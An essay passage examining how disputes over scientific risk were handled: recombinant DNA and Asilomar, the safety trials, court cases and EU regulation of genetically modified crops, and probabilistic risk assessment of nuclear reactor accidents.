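The philosopher Stephen Stich set out a way to estimate the danger while the dispute was still going on. In *The Recombinant DNA Debate* (1978) he rejects the argument that any chance of catastrophe justifies a ban, because the same principle would forbid most research, and because abandoning the research might also lead to a disaster, such as a famine that new crops could have prevented. Instead he breaks an epidemic into steps. Someone must create a pathogenic bacterium, it must escape, it must survive in nature, and it must compete successfully with wild microbes. The probability of the epidemic is the product of the four (strictly, each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened):

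P(epidemic) = P(pathogen) × P(escape) × P(survival) × P(competition)

Escape and survival can be measured, and since no probability exceeds 1, the product of their probabilities is an upper limit on the chance of an epidemic, whatever the other two are. Suppose, with invented figures, that one experiment in a thousand leads to an escape and one escaped strain in a thousand survives. The limit is then one in a million per experiment. Over a million experiments, that allows for one expected epidemic, so the argument still depends on expert judgement about the other two steps. Falmouth was in effect a judgement about the first and last steps. Because the chain ends in an epidemic, it also leaves out a slow-developing cancer in a few technicians.

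How well the process would have worked depends on which hazard was real. People would probably have noticed a K-12 strain that caused acute illness. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. Doctors identified the disease within weeks of her falling ill, but they already knew smallpox. An outbreak of a new, contagious organism might have revealed the error too late, even though the guidelines could be revised quickly.

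Pollack's original worry was a cancer that appeared twenty years after exposure, which would have been much easier to miss. The rules were relaxed within five years of the 1974 letter, when nobody had a long-term study of laboratory workers that could have settled the question. In 1986 a cluster of rare cancers among researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris prompted epidemiologists to start looking, and they found no clear link to recombinant DNA.

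There is now good evidence that ordinary cloning in E. coli K-12 is safe, because fifty years of use would have exposed most serious dangers. The evidence available in December 1978 was weaker. It gave good grounds for dismissing the risk of an epidemic, but the verdict on slower or rarer harms would probably have been the same even if those harms had been real. The absence of a disaster since then is evidence that the verdict was correct, but only slight evidence that the procedure used to reach it was reliable.

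### Fifty years later

In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers invited ethicists, lawyers and social scientists as well as biologists, and put biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms on the agenda. They did not try to produce a single statement like the one of 1975. Participants came closer to agreement than on most subjects when they discussed a proposed halt to any attempt to make mirror-image bacteria.

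Most of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such a cell might evade much of the immune system of people, animals and plants, because immune defences recognise and break down molecules by their shape. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, and might spread through ecosystems with little to stop it. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade, and urged scientists and funders not to try unless strong evidence of safety emerged. Adamala gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

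Like the 1974 letter, the warning from Adamala and her colleagues came from scientists in the field before any harm had occurred. Their fear is harder to test, though. Rowe and Martin could put a mouse virus into a crippled bacterium, seal it in a P4 laboratory and see what happened. Researchers can check how immune proteins respond to mirror molecules without making anything alive, but the decisive experiment would need the organism that Adamala and her colleagues want nobody to build. If the moratorium holds, there may never be a result like the polyoma one to argue about.

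People who propose such pauses often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as the model, and the same comparison now comes up over AI. Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study the relations between science and democracy, think it is a bad model. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing written with Krishanu Saha, they argued that Asilomar let scientists decide which risks counted and that the public came in only after the experts had framed the question. In a chapter titled *Remembering the Future* (2015), Hurlbut objected to retelling the story as one in which science always races ahead and the law struggles to catch up, because this makes it seem natural for scientists to set the terms.

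Defenders of Asilomar can reply that its narrow question got a usable answer in four days, while a meeting on weapons, human genetics and the ownership of life would probably have agreed on nothing. That is a fair defence of the meeting but a weaker defence of the closure that followed, since many people took a verdict about K-12 in laboratories as a verdict about genetic engineering. The 1976 guidelines had simply forbidden the release of recombinant organisms, and Asilomar had never settled whether engineered crops could be planted in open fields, as companies later began to do.

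## Genetically modified crops: scientific agreement without public agreement

The scientists who relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA had assessed the danger of altered bacteria in laboratories. When companies began selling engineered seed to farmers in the 1990s, a new dispute started over eating and growing the crops. It has ended in some countries but not in others. Most scientists who have studied the approved foods think they are as safe to eat as ordinary food, but governments that accept this still disagree about whether farmers should grow the crops.

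### What changes in the plant

Most genetically modified (GM) crops resist insects, survive a weedkiller, or do both. Insect-resistant plants carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The plants use it to make a protein that kills certain insects by binding to receptors in their gut. Mammals lack those receptors and digest the protein. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup. Glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need to make some amino acids, and the modified plants have a bacterial version of the enzyme that still works. A farmer can therefore spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

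Developers insert the gene with a bacterium that naturally transfers DNA into plants, or by shooting DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells. They cannot choose where it lands, so it may disturb one of the plant's own genes. A safety assessor has to consider both the new protein and any unintended change, such as a rise in a natural toxin.

In May 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would judge GM foods by their composition, not by how they were made. Companies needed its approval before selling a GM food only if they had added a substance that differed significantly from those already in the diet. Consultation was voluntary. In 1993 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development called this approach substantial equivalence. Assessors compare the GM plant with its closest unmodified relative, measuring nutrients, known toxins and allergens. If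 the two match apart from the intended trait, assessors treat the rest of the food as equally safe and concentrate on the added protein.

This kind of assessment can catch a danger. The seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to make them better animal feed. Julie Nordlee and her colleagues reported in 1996 that the added protein reacted with blood serum from eight of nine people allergic to Brazil nuts, and Pioneer stopped developing the soybeans. But the researchers knew what to look for, because the gene came from a food that often causes allergies. A protein that people had never eaten would have been harder to judge.

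In 1999 Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer argued in *Nature* that substantial equivalence was not a scientific concept, because nobody had defined how different a food could be before it stopped being equivalent. They also pointed out that the Roundup-tolerant soybeans in the approval tests had been grown without Roundup, although farmers would spray their crops with it. Defenders replied that the comparison was only a starting point for deciding what else to test, and the international food standards body, Codex Alimentarius, adopted that reading in 2003. That answers the first complaint fairly well. The second concerned a gap in the evidence, which remained until researchers ran feeding trials with sprayed crops.

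### The same evidence and two policies

Farmers planted about 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996, mostly in the Americas. They planted 28 million in 1998 and 190 million in 2019. More than 90% of US soybeans, maize and cotton are now genetically modified.

The European Union also approved several GM crops at first, but stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. No law imposed the halt, so people call it a de facto moratorium. It ended in May 2004, after the EU had adopted those rules, when the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

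The two sides had much the same evidence. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed many of the delayed products and found no reason to think them dangerous. But in March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. That autumn, shipments of GM soya reached Europe, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. The new traits saved work for farmers but didn't make food noticeably cheaper or better for shoppers. A shopper who saw no benefit and distrusted official assurances could reasonably refuse even a very small risk.

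In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules require countries to base food safety restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that a general moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003 had caused "undue delay" in handling applications, including those for 24 of the 27 products at issue. It also ruled against six member countries' bans on crops the EU had already approved. The panel found that no risk assessment supported the bans, and that the countries could not claim there was too little evidence for one, because the EU's committees had been able to assess the crops.

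The panel expressly declined to decide whether GM foods were safe or whether they were "like" conventional foods. It did not rule that the EU had to stop requiring approval before sale. It would probably have condemned the general moratorium even if one of the delayed products had been harmful, because the complaint was that Europe had failed to reach decisions. The ruling on the moratorium therefore has a truth-tracking ratio close to 1 on the health question. Europe kept its approval system, and its governments continued to disagree about almost every application.

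### Two experiments on rats

On 10 August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. His employer, the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, suspended him within days and barred him from discussing the work. The potatoes, which no company was selling, contained a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects plants against insects.

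Pusztai and the pathologist Stanley Ewen published part of the work in *The Lancet* in October 1999. They had fed six groups of six rats GM potatoes, ordinary potatoes of the parent variety, or ordinary potatoes with added lectin, either raw or boiled, for ten days. The diet with added lectin was a sensible control because it could separate the lectin's effects from those of the genetic modification. They attributed a thickening of the stomach lining mainly to the lectin. Rats that ate raw GM potatoes also had changes in the small intestine, which Ewen and Pusztai thought might come from another part of the inserted DNA or from the modification process.

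A Royal Society review had already concluded in June 1999 that the work was too flawed to support any conclusion. In a commentary published alongside the paper, Harry Kuiper and two colleagues noted that the GM potatoes differed from the parent variety in starch and other constituents, and that all the diets were low in protein, which can itself affect a rat's growth and immunity. The experiment therefore could not show whether the intestinal changes came from genetic modification or from other differences between the potatoes. Under substantial equivalence, such a difference in composition would itself have been a reason for more tests.

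Pusztai's treatment probably did more than his data to keep the dispute going. To judge a finding that GM food is safe, an outsider needs to know whether a bad result could have reached the public, and the British public had just watched an institute silence a scientist who reported one. Over the next year, British newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein food" and supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands.

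Gilles-Éric Séralini of the University of Caen and his colleagues ran a much longer trial, lasting two years, and published it in *Food and Chemical Toxicology* in September 2012. They divided 200 rats into 20 single-sex groups of ten. Some groups ate diets containing 11%, 22% or 33% NK603, a Roundup-tolerant maize, grown with or without Roundup. Others drank water containing one of three concentrations of Roundup. Only ten males and ten females were controls. The paper included photographs of rats with very large tumours. By the average lifespan of the controls, 30% of control males and 20% of control females had died, compared with up to 50% of males and 70% of females in some groups fed GM maize.

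The rats were Sprague-Dawleys, a strain that often develops tumours with age whatever it eats. International guidelines for cancer studies call for at least 50 animals of each sex in each group, partly so that researchers can tell a real effect from tumours that would have appeared anyway. If the diets made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven deaths in one group of ten and two in another would still occur by chance about 7% of the time in a single comparison, and the females alone allowed nine comparisons with the controls. The harm did not rise steadily with the dose, and some treated groups outlived the controls.

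Séralini answered that he had designed his study to test for long-term toxicity, not cancer, and that Monsanto's own 90-day trial of the same maize had analysed blood from only ten rats per group. He was right that regulators had accepted small samples from industry. But small samples provide only weak evidence of either safety or harm, and his study could not have distinguished dangerous maize from harmless maize.

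The journal's editor, Wallace Hayes, retracted the paper in November 2013. He said he had found no fraud but that the results were inconclusive, an unusual reason for a retraction. The journal had recently given an editorial post to a former Monsanto scientist, and company documents released in American lawsuits in 2017 showed that Hayes had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto in 2012. He said he was not under contract when he retracted the paper. Séralini's funding deserves the same scrutiny, since French supermarket chains had helped pay for the trial. *Environmental Sciences Europe* republished the study in 2014. Kenya had banned imports of GM food in November 2012, partly because of the study, and did not lift the ban until 2022.

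### Public money for longer trials

The EU and the French government paid for larger trials, all of them in a strain of rat that develops fewer tumours.

| Project | Who paid | GM maize | Longest feeding period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | European Union | MON810, resistant to insects | One year | No harmful effects |
| G-TwYST | European Union | NK603, grown with and without Roundup | Two years | No harmful effects |
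| GMO90+ | French government | MON810 and NK603 | Six months | No biologically meaningful effects |

G-TwYST was the closest test of Séralini's claim. The cancer part of the study used 50 rats of each sex per group, and the maize made up 11% or 33% of the diet. If NK603 had raised the death rate from 20% to 70%, the increase would have been obvious in groups of that size. The GMO90+ team also looked for earlier signs of harm by measuring gene activity and the products of the rats' metabolism.

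Miller's tobacco example shows the danger of a consensus that rests on research paid for by one side. Governments paid for these trials, including several that opposed GM crops and would have welcomed evidence of harm. The trials are therefore good evidence that these two kinds of maize do not cause large harms in rats. They can't rule out rare harms, because even if no rat in a group of 50 develops a disease, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Researchers also can't feed rats a hundred times the normal dose, as they would with a purified chemical, because a rat that ate only maize would be malnourished.

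The results changed few positions. Séralini stood by his claims. The European Commission had made routine 90-day feeding trials compulsory in 2013, and the requirement was still in force when G-TwYST finished in 2018. The GRACE and G-TwYST researchers advised against it because such trials add little unless assessors have a specific reason for concern. European governments remained divided over approvals.

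### How far the agreement extends

*Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies, reviewed more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than other foods. It also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had been eating GM foods since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly had not. For cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism and food allergies, it found no difference in pattern that GM food would explain.

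Kehoe never had such a comparison, because lead was everywhere. But comparing whole countries is crude, since Americans and Europeans differ in many other habits. It would probably reveal a large effect but could easily miss a small or slow one. Farm animals provide a rough check. Alison Van Eenennaam and Amy Young (2014) compared American records for more than 100 billion animals from before and after GM feed became standard, and found no decline in their health. Van Eenennaam had once worked for Monsanto, but the records were public. Most of the animals had died young, so the records provide little evidence about the diseases of old age.

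The Academies' committee supported the companies on food safety but was less positive about the promised benefits. Insect-resistant crops had reduced losses where pests were bad, and farmers had often used less insecticide. But American yields had not risen faster after GM crops arrived than before. The committee also agreed with many of the companies' critics that heavy reliance on glyphosate had produced resistant weeds, which it called a major agricultural problem.

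Sheldon Krimsky, who studied the ethics of science at Tufts University, argued in *An Illusory Consensus behind GMO Health Assessment* (2015) that scientific agreement on the safety of eating GM food was overstated. He listed 26 animal studies that reported harm or uncertainty, and described how colleagues had attacked scientists who published such results. Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues (2015) made a similar case in *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, a statement with about 300 signatories. They objected that nobody had tracked and compared the health of people who ate GM food and people who did not, and that many studies on the lists that defenders of GM food cited had not tested its safety.

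Alexander Panchin and Alexander Tuzhikov replied in 2017 by reanalysing several influential studies that had reported harm. The original researchers had measured dozens of things in each animal without allowing for the number of comparisons. Even if a crop is harmless, twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold will produce one "significant" difference on average. When Panchin and Tuzhikov corrected for this, the evidence of harm disappeared. Defenders of the consensus also point out that a signed statement shows only that some scientists dissent, which is compatible with a large majority disagreeing with them.

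The complaint about missing human studies is harder to dismiss. American food carried no mandatory GM label for more than 25 years, so researchers could not easily tell who had eaten GM food. Financial ties are also a concern. Johan Diels and colleagues (2011) examined 94 studies and found that those with an industry employee among the authors were more likely to favour the product. Krimsky and Tim Schwab (2017) reported that six of the 20 members of the Academies' committee had undisclosed financial conflicts of interest. These are good reasons to discount some of the agreement, but they don't explain why the European trials, which had different funders and were partly designed to answer the critics, reached the same conclusion.

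A careful outsider should therefore accept that the GM foods people have eaten in quantity since 1996 very probably cause no large harm. This is a narrower claim than either side usually makes, and a new crop with a different protein still needs its own assessment.

### What the public thinks

In 2015 the Pew Research Center reported that 88% of the American scientists it surveyed, all members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, thought GM food was generally safe to eat. Only 37% of the public agreed, the widest gap on any question in the survey. Most of the scientists were not specialists in food safety, so the 88% measures trust in the relevant experts more than the judgement of those experts.

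Later polls do not suggest that the public came to agree with scientists. In 2018 Pew found that 49% of Americans thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods, up from 39% in 2016. In Pew's survey of 20 countries, published in 2020, a median of 48% called GM food unsafe and 13% called it safe. In the United States the figures were 38% and 27%, and most of the rest said they did not know enough to say. Because Pew offered that answer in the 2020 survey, the 27% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37%.

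Some opposition does not depend on safety. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) found that 64% of a sample of Americans opposed genetic modification, and that 71% of the opponents wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. More safety trials are unlikely to persuade someone who thinks moving genes between species is wrong in itself.

### Questions that feeding trials cannot answer

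Companies patent GM seed and usually forbid farmers to save it for the next season. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013) the US Supreme Court unanimously held that a farmer who grew new generations of patented soybeans without permission had infringed the patent. A patented crop may be safe, so people can accept every finding from studies on rats and still object to a few companies controlling seed.

Labelling is also a separate issue. It is reasonable for shoppers to want to know how their food was made, and for companies to object that a label on a harmless ingredient looks like a warning. Evidence from Vermont undercuts the companies' fear. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) found that opposition to GM food there fell by 19%, relative to the rest of the country, after the state made labels compulsory. By the time their study came out, Congress had replaced Vermont's law with a weaker national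 one, which became compulsory in 2022.

Some disputes about farming are factual, and settling them takes field experiments. From 1999 the British government paid for trials on more than 60 farms for each crop. Researchers split each field, planted one half with a herbicide-tolerant GM crop and the other with the conventional version, and counted weeds, seeds and insects. In 2003 they reported that the GM halves of the beet and spring oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds and seeds, and therefore less food for birds and insects, while the GM halves of the maize fields had more. The difference came from the herbicides that farmers used with each crop, not directly from the altered genes. The trials were a good test because they could have favoured either side, and the results partly supported both. They could not settle how much extra weed control would justify losing some birds.

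Horst (2010) argues in *Collective Closure?* that such conflicts are about more than any single decision. She analysed 104 opinion pieces about biotechnology research in four Danish newspapers and found that the writers relied on rival ideas of how society should work. Some wanted each institution to keep to its proper role, others trusted markets, and others saw powerful systems corrupting the community. Denmark had promoted public debate on biotechnology for decades, but Horst predicted that debate would never resolve the controversies because people also disagreed about what debate was for. Her sample was not mainly about crops, but her argument also applies to them and to the parts of the AI dispute that are about values.

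The EU eventually acknowledged the difference in law. Since 2015 its members have been able to ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, without claiming that it is dangerous. Seventeen countries, and regions of two others, soon did so. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya every year to feed its animals. *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, from the campaign group GMWatch, attributes the near absence of GM crops from European fields to consumers and the market. This is broadly right, though the rules also discouraged growers.

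### Europe's rules for edited plants

Gene editing revived the argument over equivalence in Europe. Tools such as CRISPR can change a few letters of a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding a gene from another species. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) repeats a comparison of CRISPR to a surgeon's scalpel and of the older methods to a blacksmith's hammer. In July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice nevertheless ruled that the law on GM organisms covered plants made with the newer techniques.

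On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted different rules. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, according to the European Commission, the old GM rules still cover edited plants. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and officials will treat them largely like ordinary plants. Breeders must label the seed, but the food will carry no label. Plants with more extensive changes fall into category 2 and need a risk assessment, an authorisation and full labelling.

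As Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains, the EU is moving towards judging a plant by its final genetic make-up instead of by how breeders made it. The FDA adopted much the same principle in 1992. But Parliament insisted that a plant edited to tolerate herbicides or produce an insecticide could not qualify for category 1, however small its genetic changes. Those traits were at the centre of the old quarrel over farming, so excluding them makes sense as a judgement about farming but makes little sense as one about food safety.

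The old quarrel was also about ownership. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that under the new law breeders may patent the plants, except for traits or sequences that occur in nature, while farmers may still save and replant seed. Organic farmers may not use edited plants from either category. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austria's GM-free food producers, complains that its members will find the plants hard to avoid because the law drops labelling and traceability for most of the new products. The organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) says that the law breaches the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it.

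In September Slovakia challenged the regulation at the EU's Court of Justice, and a group led by the German organic plant breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat filed a separate case at the lower General Court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. England's own looser law for edited plants was also challenged, and the High Court was due to consider in November what remedy to order, according to *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026). European lawmakers have settled the question for a new class of plants but not for older GM crops. Restrictions on the older crops remain, as GMWatch's *Review 606* acknowledges while complaining about the industry's success with the new ones.

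### Golden Rice in court

In 2000 the European scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced Golden Rice, which has added genes that make its grains produce beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that a lack of vitamin A blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries. Golden Rice offers the people who eat it a benefit that herbicide-tolerant soya does not. Public institutes developed it for farmers in Asia, which weakens the objection that GM crops exist to enrich seed companies.

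The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) lists safety approvals for the rice from Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States in 2018, and from the Philippines in 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting. Opponents had protested since the institute applied for field trials. The farmers' network MASIPAG and Greenpeace sent a joint letter of objection in April 2017, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals, and later asked the courts for a writ of *kalikasan*, a Philippine legal remedy for large-scale environmental harm.

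On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant Bt eggplant. Bautista reports in *CA stops GMO production* that the court relied on a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects. According to Rappler, the order would last until government agencies submitted proof of safety and showed they had met every legal requirement. The court kept the ban in a modified decision that August, and Greenpeace welcomed the decision as a defence of the right to a healthy environment.

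Courts can properly ask whether officials followed the law, and the answer could differ from one crop to another. But no experiment can provide full certainty, so a court that strictly required it would stop a harmless rice as readily as a harmful one. Such a ruling is therefore almost no evidence about whether the rice is safe. Similarly, Kehoe's rule allowed sales of leaded petrol to continue until critics proved harm, so continued sales were poor evidence that it was safe. Waiting also harms children who lack vitamin A, and a rule based only on the risks of the rice leaves out that harm.

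An earlier case, over Bt eggplant, was no more informative. The Supreme Court stopped field tests of the crop in December 2015, then reversed itself in July 2016 after the crop's backers argued that the case was moot (Torres and Domingo, 2016, *SC reverses ruling on Bt ‘talong’ tests*). PhilRice has appealed to the same court over Golden Rice. The judges were still reviewing that case in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin, 2025).

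Industry has helped teach judges about crop biotechnology. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a workshop that ISAAA, which promotes the technology, ran with the industry association CropLife Philippines in the autumn of 2026 for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. ISAAA had held an earlier one with the seed and chemical company Bayer in September 2025, while the Golden Rice appeal was before the Supreme Court. The science presented may well have been sound, but if the Supreme Court rules for the rice, opponents will have a fair reason to ask whether the workshops influenced the judges.

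Filipino farmers have grown insect-resistant GM maize since the early 2000s, and in April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial planting. MASIPAG called for its suspension, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). The network cited weak safety checks, but it also argued that malnutrition comes from poverty, rising prices and falling wages, and that corporate seed would push small farmers into debt. Public institutes developed this rice too, so the concern about corporate ownership applies less well to it. Good safety results would not answer the argument about poverty.

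## Nuclear power: a dispute that faded and came back

The dispute over nuclear power faded in much of the West for decades, although nobody had settled how dangerous reactors are. American campaigners had few new plants to oppose after utilities stopped ordering them in the late 1970s, and Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Since 2025, several governments have reopened the dispute.

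People disagreed about five things: how likely a severe accident is, how much harm small doses of radiation do, whether anyone can keep the waste isolated for many thousands of years, whether civilian reactors help countries make weapons, and whether the electricity is worth the cost. The answers are largely independent, since a reactor can be safe and still cost too much.

A good safety record does little to settle the questions about weapons and waste. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the American waste site in 1987, but the state fought the plan for two decades and the Obama administration abandoned it. Most American spent fuel is still at the power stations.

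### A regulator that promoted the industry

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and regulating its safety. Three years later Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people. The AEC called such an accident extremely unlikely but could not calculate how unlikely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that an update in the mid-1960s produced worse figures because reactors had grown, and that the AEC withheld it. The agency released it in 1973 under threat of a lawsuit. The update's worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths.

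By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities as well. The AEC's general manager hoped the new study would bury the old one. Commissioner James Ramey did not want Rasmussen to study the consequences of accidents until he had shown that they were improbable. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," Ramey said in January 1973.

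The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a conflict of interest from the start, because it was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In the leaded petrol dispute, the conflict had come from a contract that gave the Ethyl Corporation a veto over the government's research. Critics accused the AEC of silencing one of its own staff at hearings on emergency cooling in 1972, and even its allies in Congress began to talk of breaking it up. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and the promotional work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

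### Estimating an accident that had never happened

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, because splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments in it. At first this heat is a few per cent of the heat at full power, which is enough to melt the fuel and release radioactive material if the cooling fails.

No American plant of the standard water-cooled type had ever melted its fuel, so engineers could not estimate the risk by counting accidents, and their guesses varied widely. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

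Rasmussen solved this by breaking the accident into smaller failures that people had seen often enough to count, such as those of pumps, valves and generators. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and uses an event tree to follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large pipe bursts once in 10,000 years at a given reactor, that electric power then fails in 2 of every 1,000 cases, and that the emergency cooling fails in 1 of every 100 cases even when it has power.

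| After the pipe bursts | Emergency cooling | Core | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power works | Works | Intact | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Power works | Fails | Melts | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Power fails | Cannot run | Melts | 1 in 5,000,000 |

The two sequences that end in a melt have a combined frequency of about 1.2 in a million per year. A full assessment adds up thousands of such sequences from many kinds of starting events.

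Engineers use a fault tree to calculate the chance that a single system fails, working backwards from the failure to its possible causes. The safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current for their controls, so losing either one disables them. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, at least one of them fails in about two cases in 1,000, which is the figure in the example. The alternating current fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so the engineer multiplies those two probabilities instead of adding them.

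This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a flood big enough to disable both the generators and the pumps comes once in 10,000 years. That flood alone would melt the core about eighty times as often as all the sequences in the table combined. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team searched hard for such failures, but nobody can prove that a tree is complete.

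### A figure and its partial withdrawal

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year. About 60 people worked on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million.

The core-melt figure was far higher than the AEC had expected. According to Wellock, officials had approved the full study believing it would confirm the old assumption of one in a million. The team also found that the main contributors were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas designers had concentrated on huge pipe breaks. The method could therefore produce an answer its sponsor did not want, unlike Kehoe's comparisons of lead levels.

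The estimated consequences were reassuring, because the team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody outside the plant. The report's executive summary stated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. But this comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. Another table in the summary showed that an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year might cause 170 extra cancers a year for decades among ten million people.

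In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, particularly its executive summary, the NRC appointed seven specialists under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated the margin of error. The data were limited, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study's team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures properly. Other errors made the estimate too pessimistic, since the team had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

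The reviewers also complained that the NRC's research and regulation gave too little weight to the study's most useful result, the importance of small leaks and human error.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study. In a statement sent to Congress by the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), the commissioners said they no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, though they still supported wider use of its method. Four days later, in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, Commissioner Gilinsky (1979) urged his colleagues to publish a short account of why the NRC licensed reactors, which he thought they "should have done long since". The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast that month, reported that the Carter administration was trying to speed up the approval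 of new plants.

Ten weeks after the statement, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained out of a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Rasmussen's team had correctly identified which kinds of failure to worry about, although their critics were right that the numbers were uncertain. The accident revived interest in the team's method, and by the early 1980s the NRC was using it to set priorities for inspections and research.

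### Predicted and observed core melts

In 1975, nobody could have checked Rasmussen's figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A rough check is now possible because the world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total. Estimates of the total when the Fukushima reactors melted in 2011 cluster around 14,500, and a little over 400 reactors have run since then. Records from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fit this total. The 417 reactors in service in July 2026 had a combined age of nearly 14,000 years, and closed reactors account for the rest.

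| What we count | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's prediction | 1 | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years |
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Melted reactors: one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| A wider list that includes partial fuel damage and early experimental reactors | 11 | 1 in 1,800 |

The wider list comes from the physicist Thomas Cochran, a long-standing critic of the industry. The NRC report *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) compares his count with others.

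The strength of the evidence against Rasmussen's rate depends on whether we count the Fukushima meltdowns as one accident, for a total of three, or separately, for a total of five. If his rate were correct for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more independent accidents by now would be about 8%, and of five or more about 0.4%. But the Fukushima meltdowns were not independent, because a single earthquake cut off outside power to the site and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup equipment of neighbouring reactors. Three is therefore the fairer count, and it is only mild evidence that his rate was too low.

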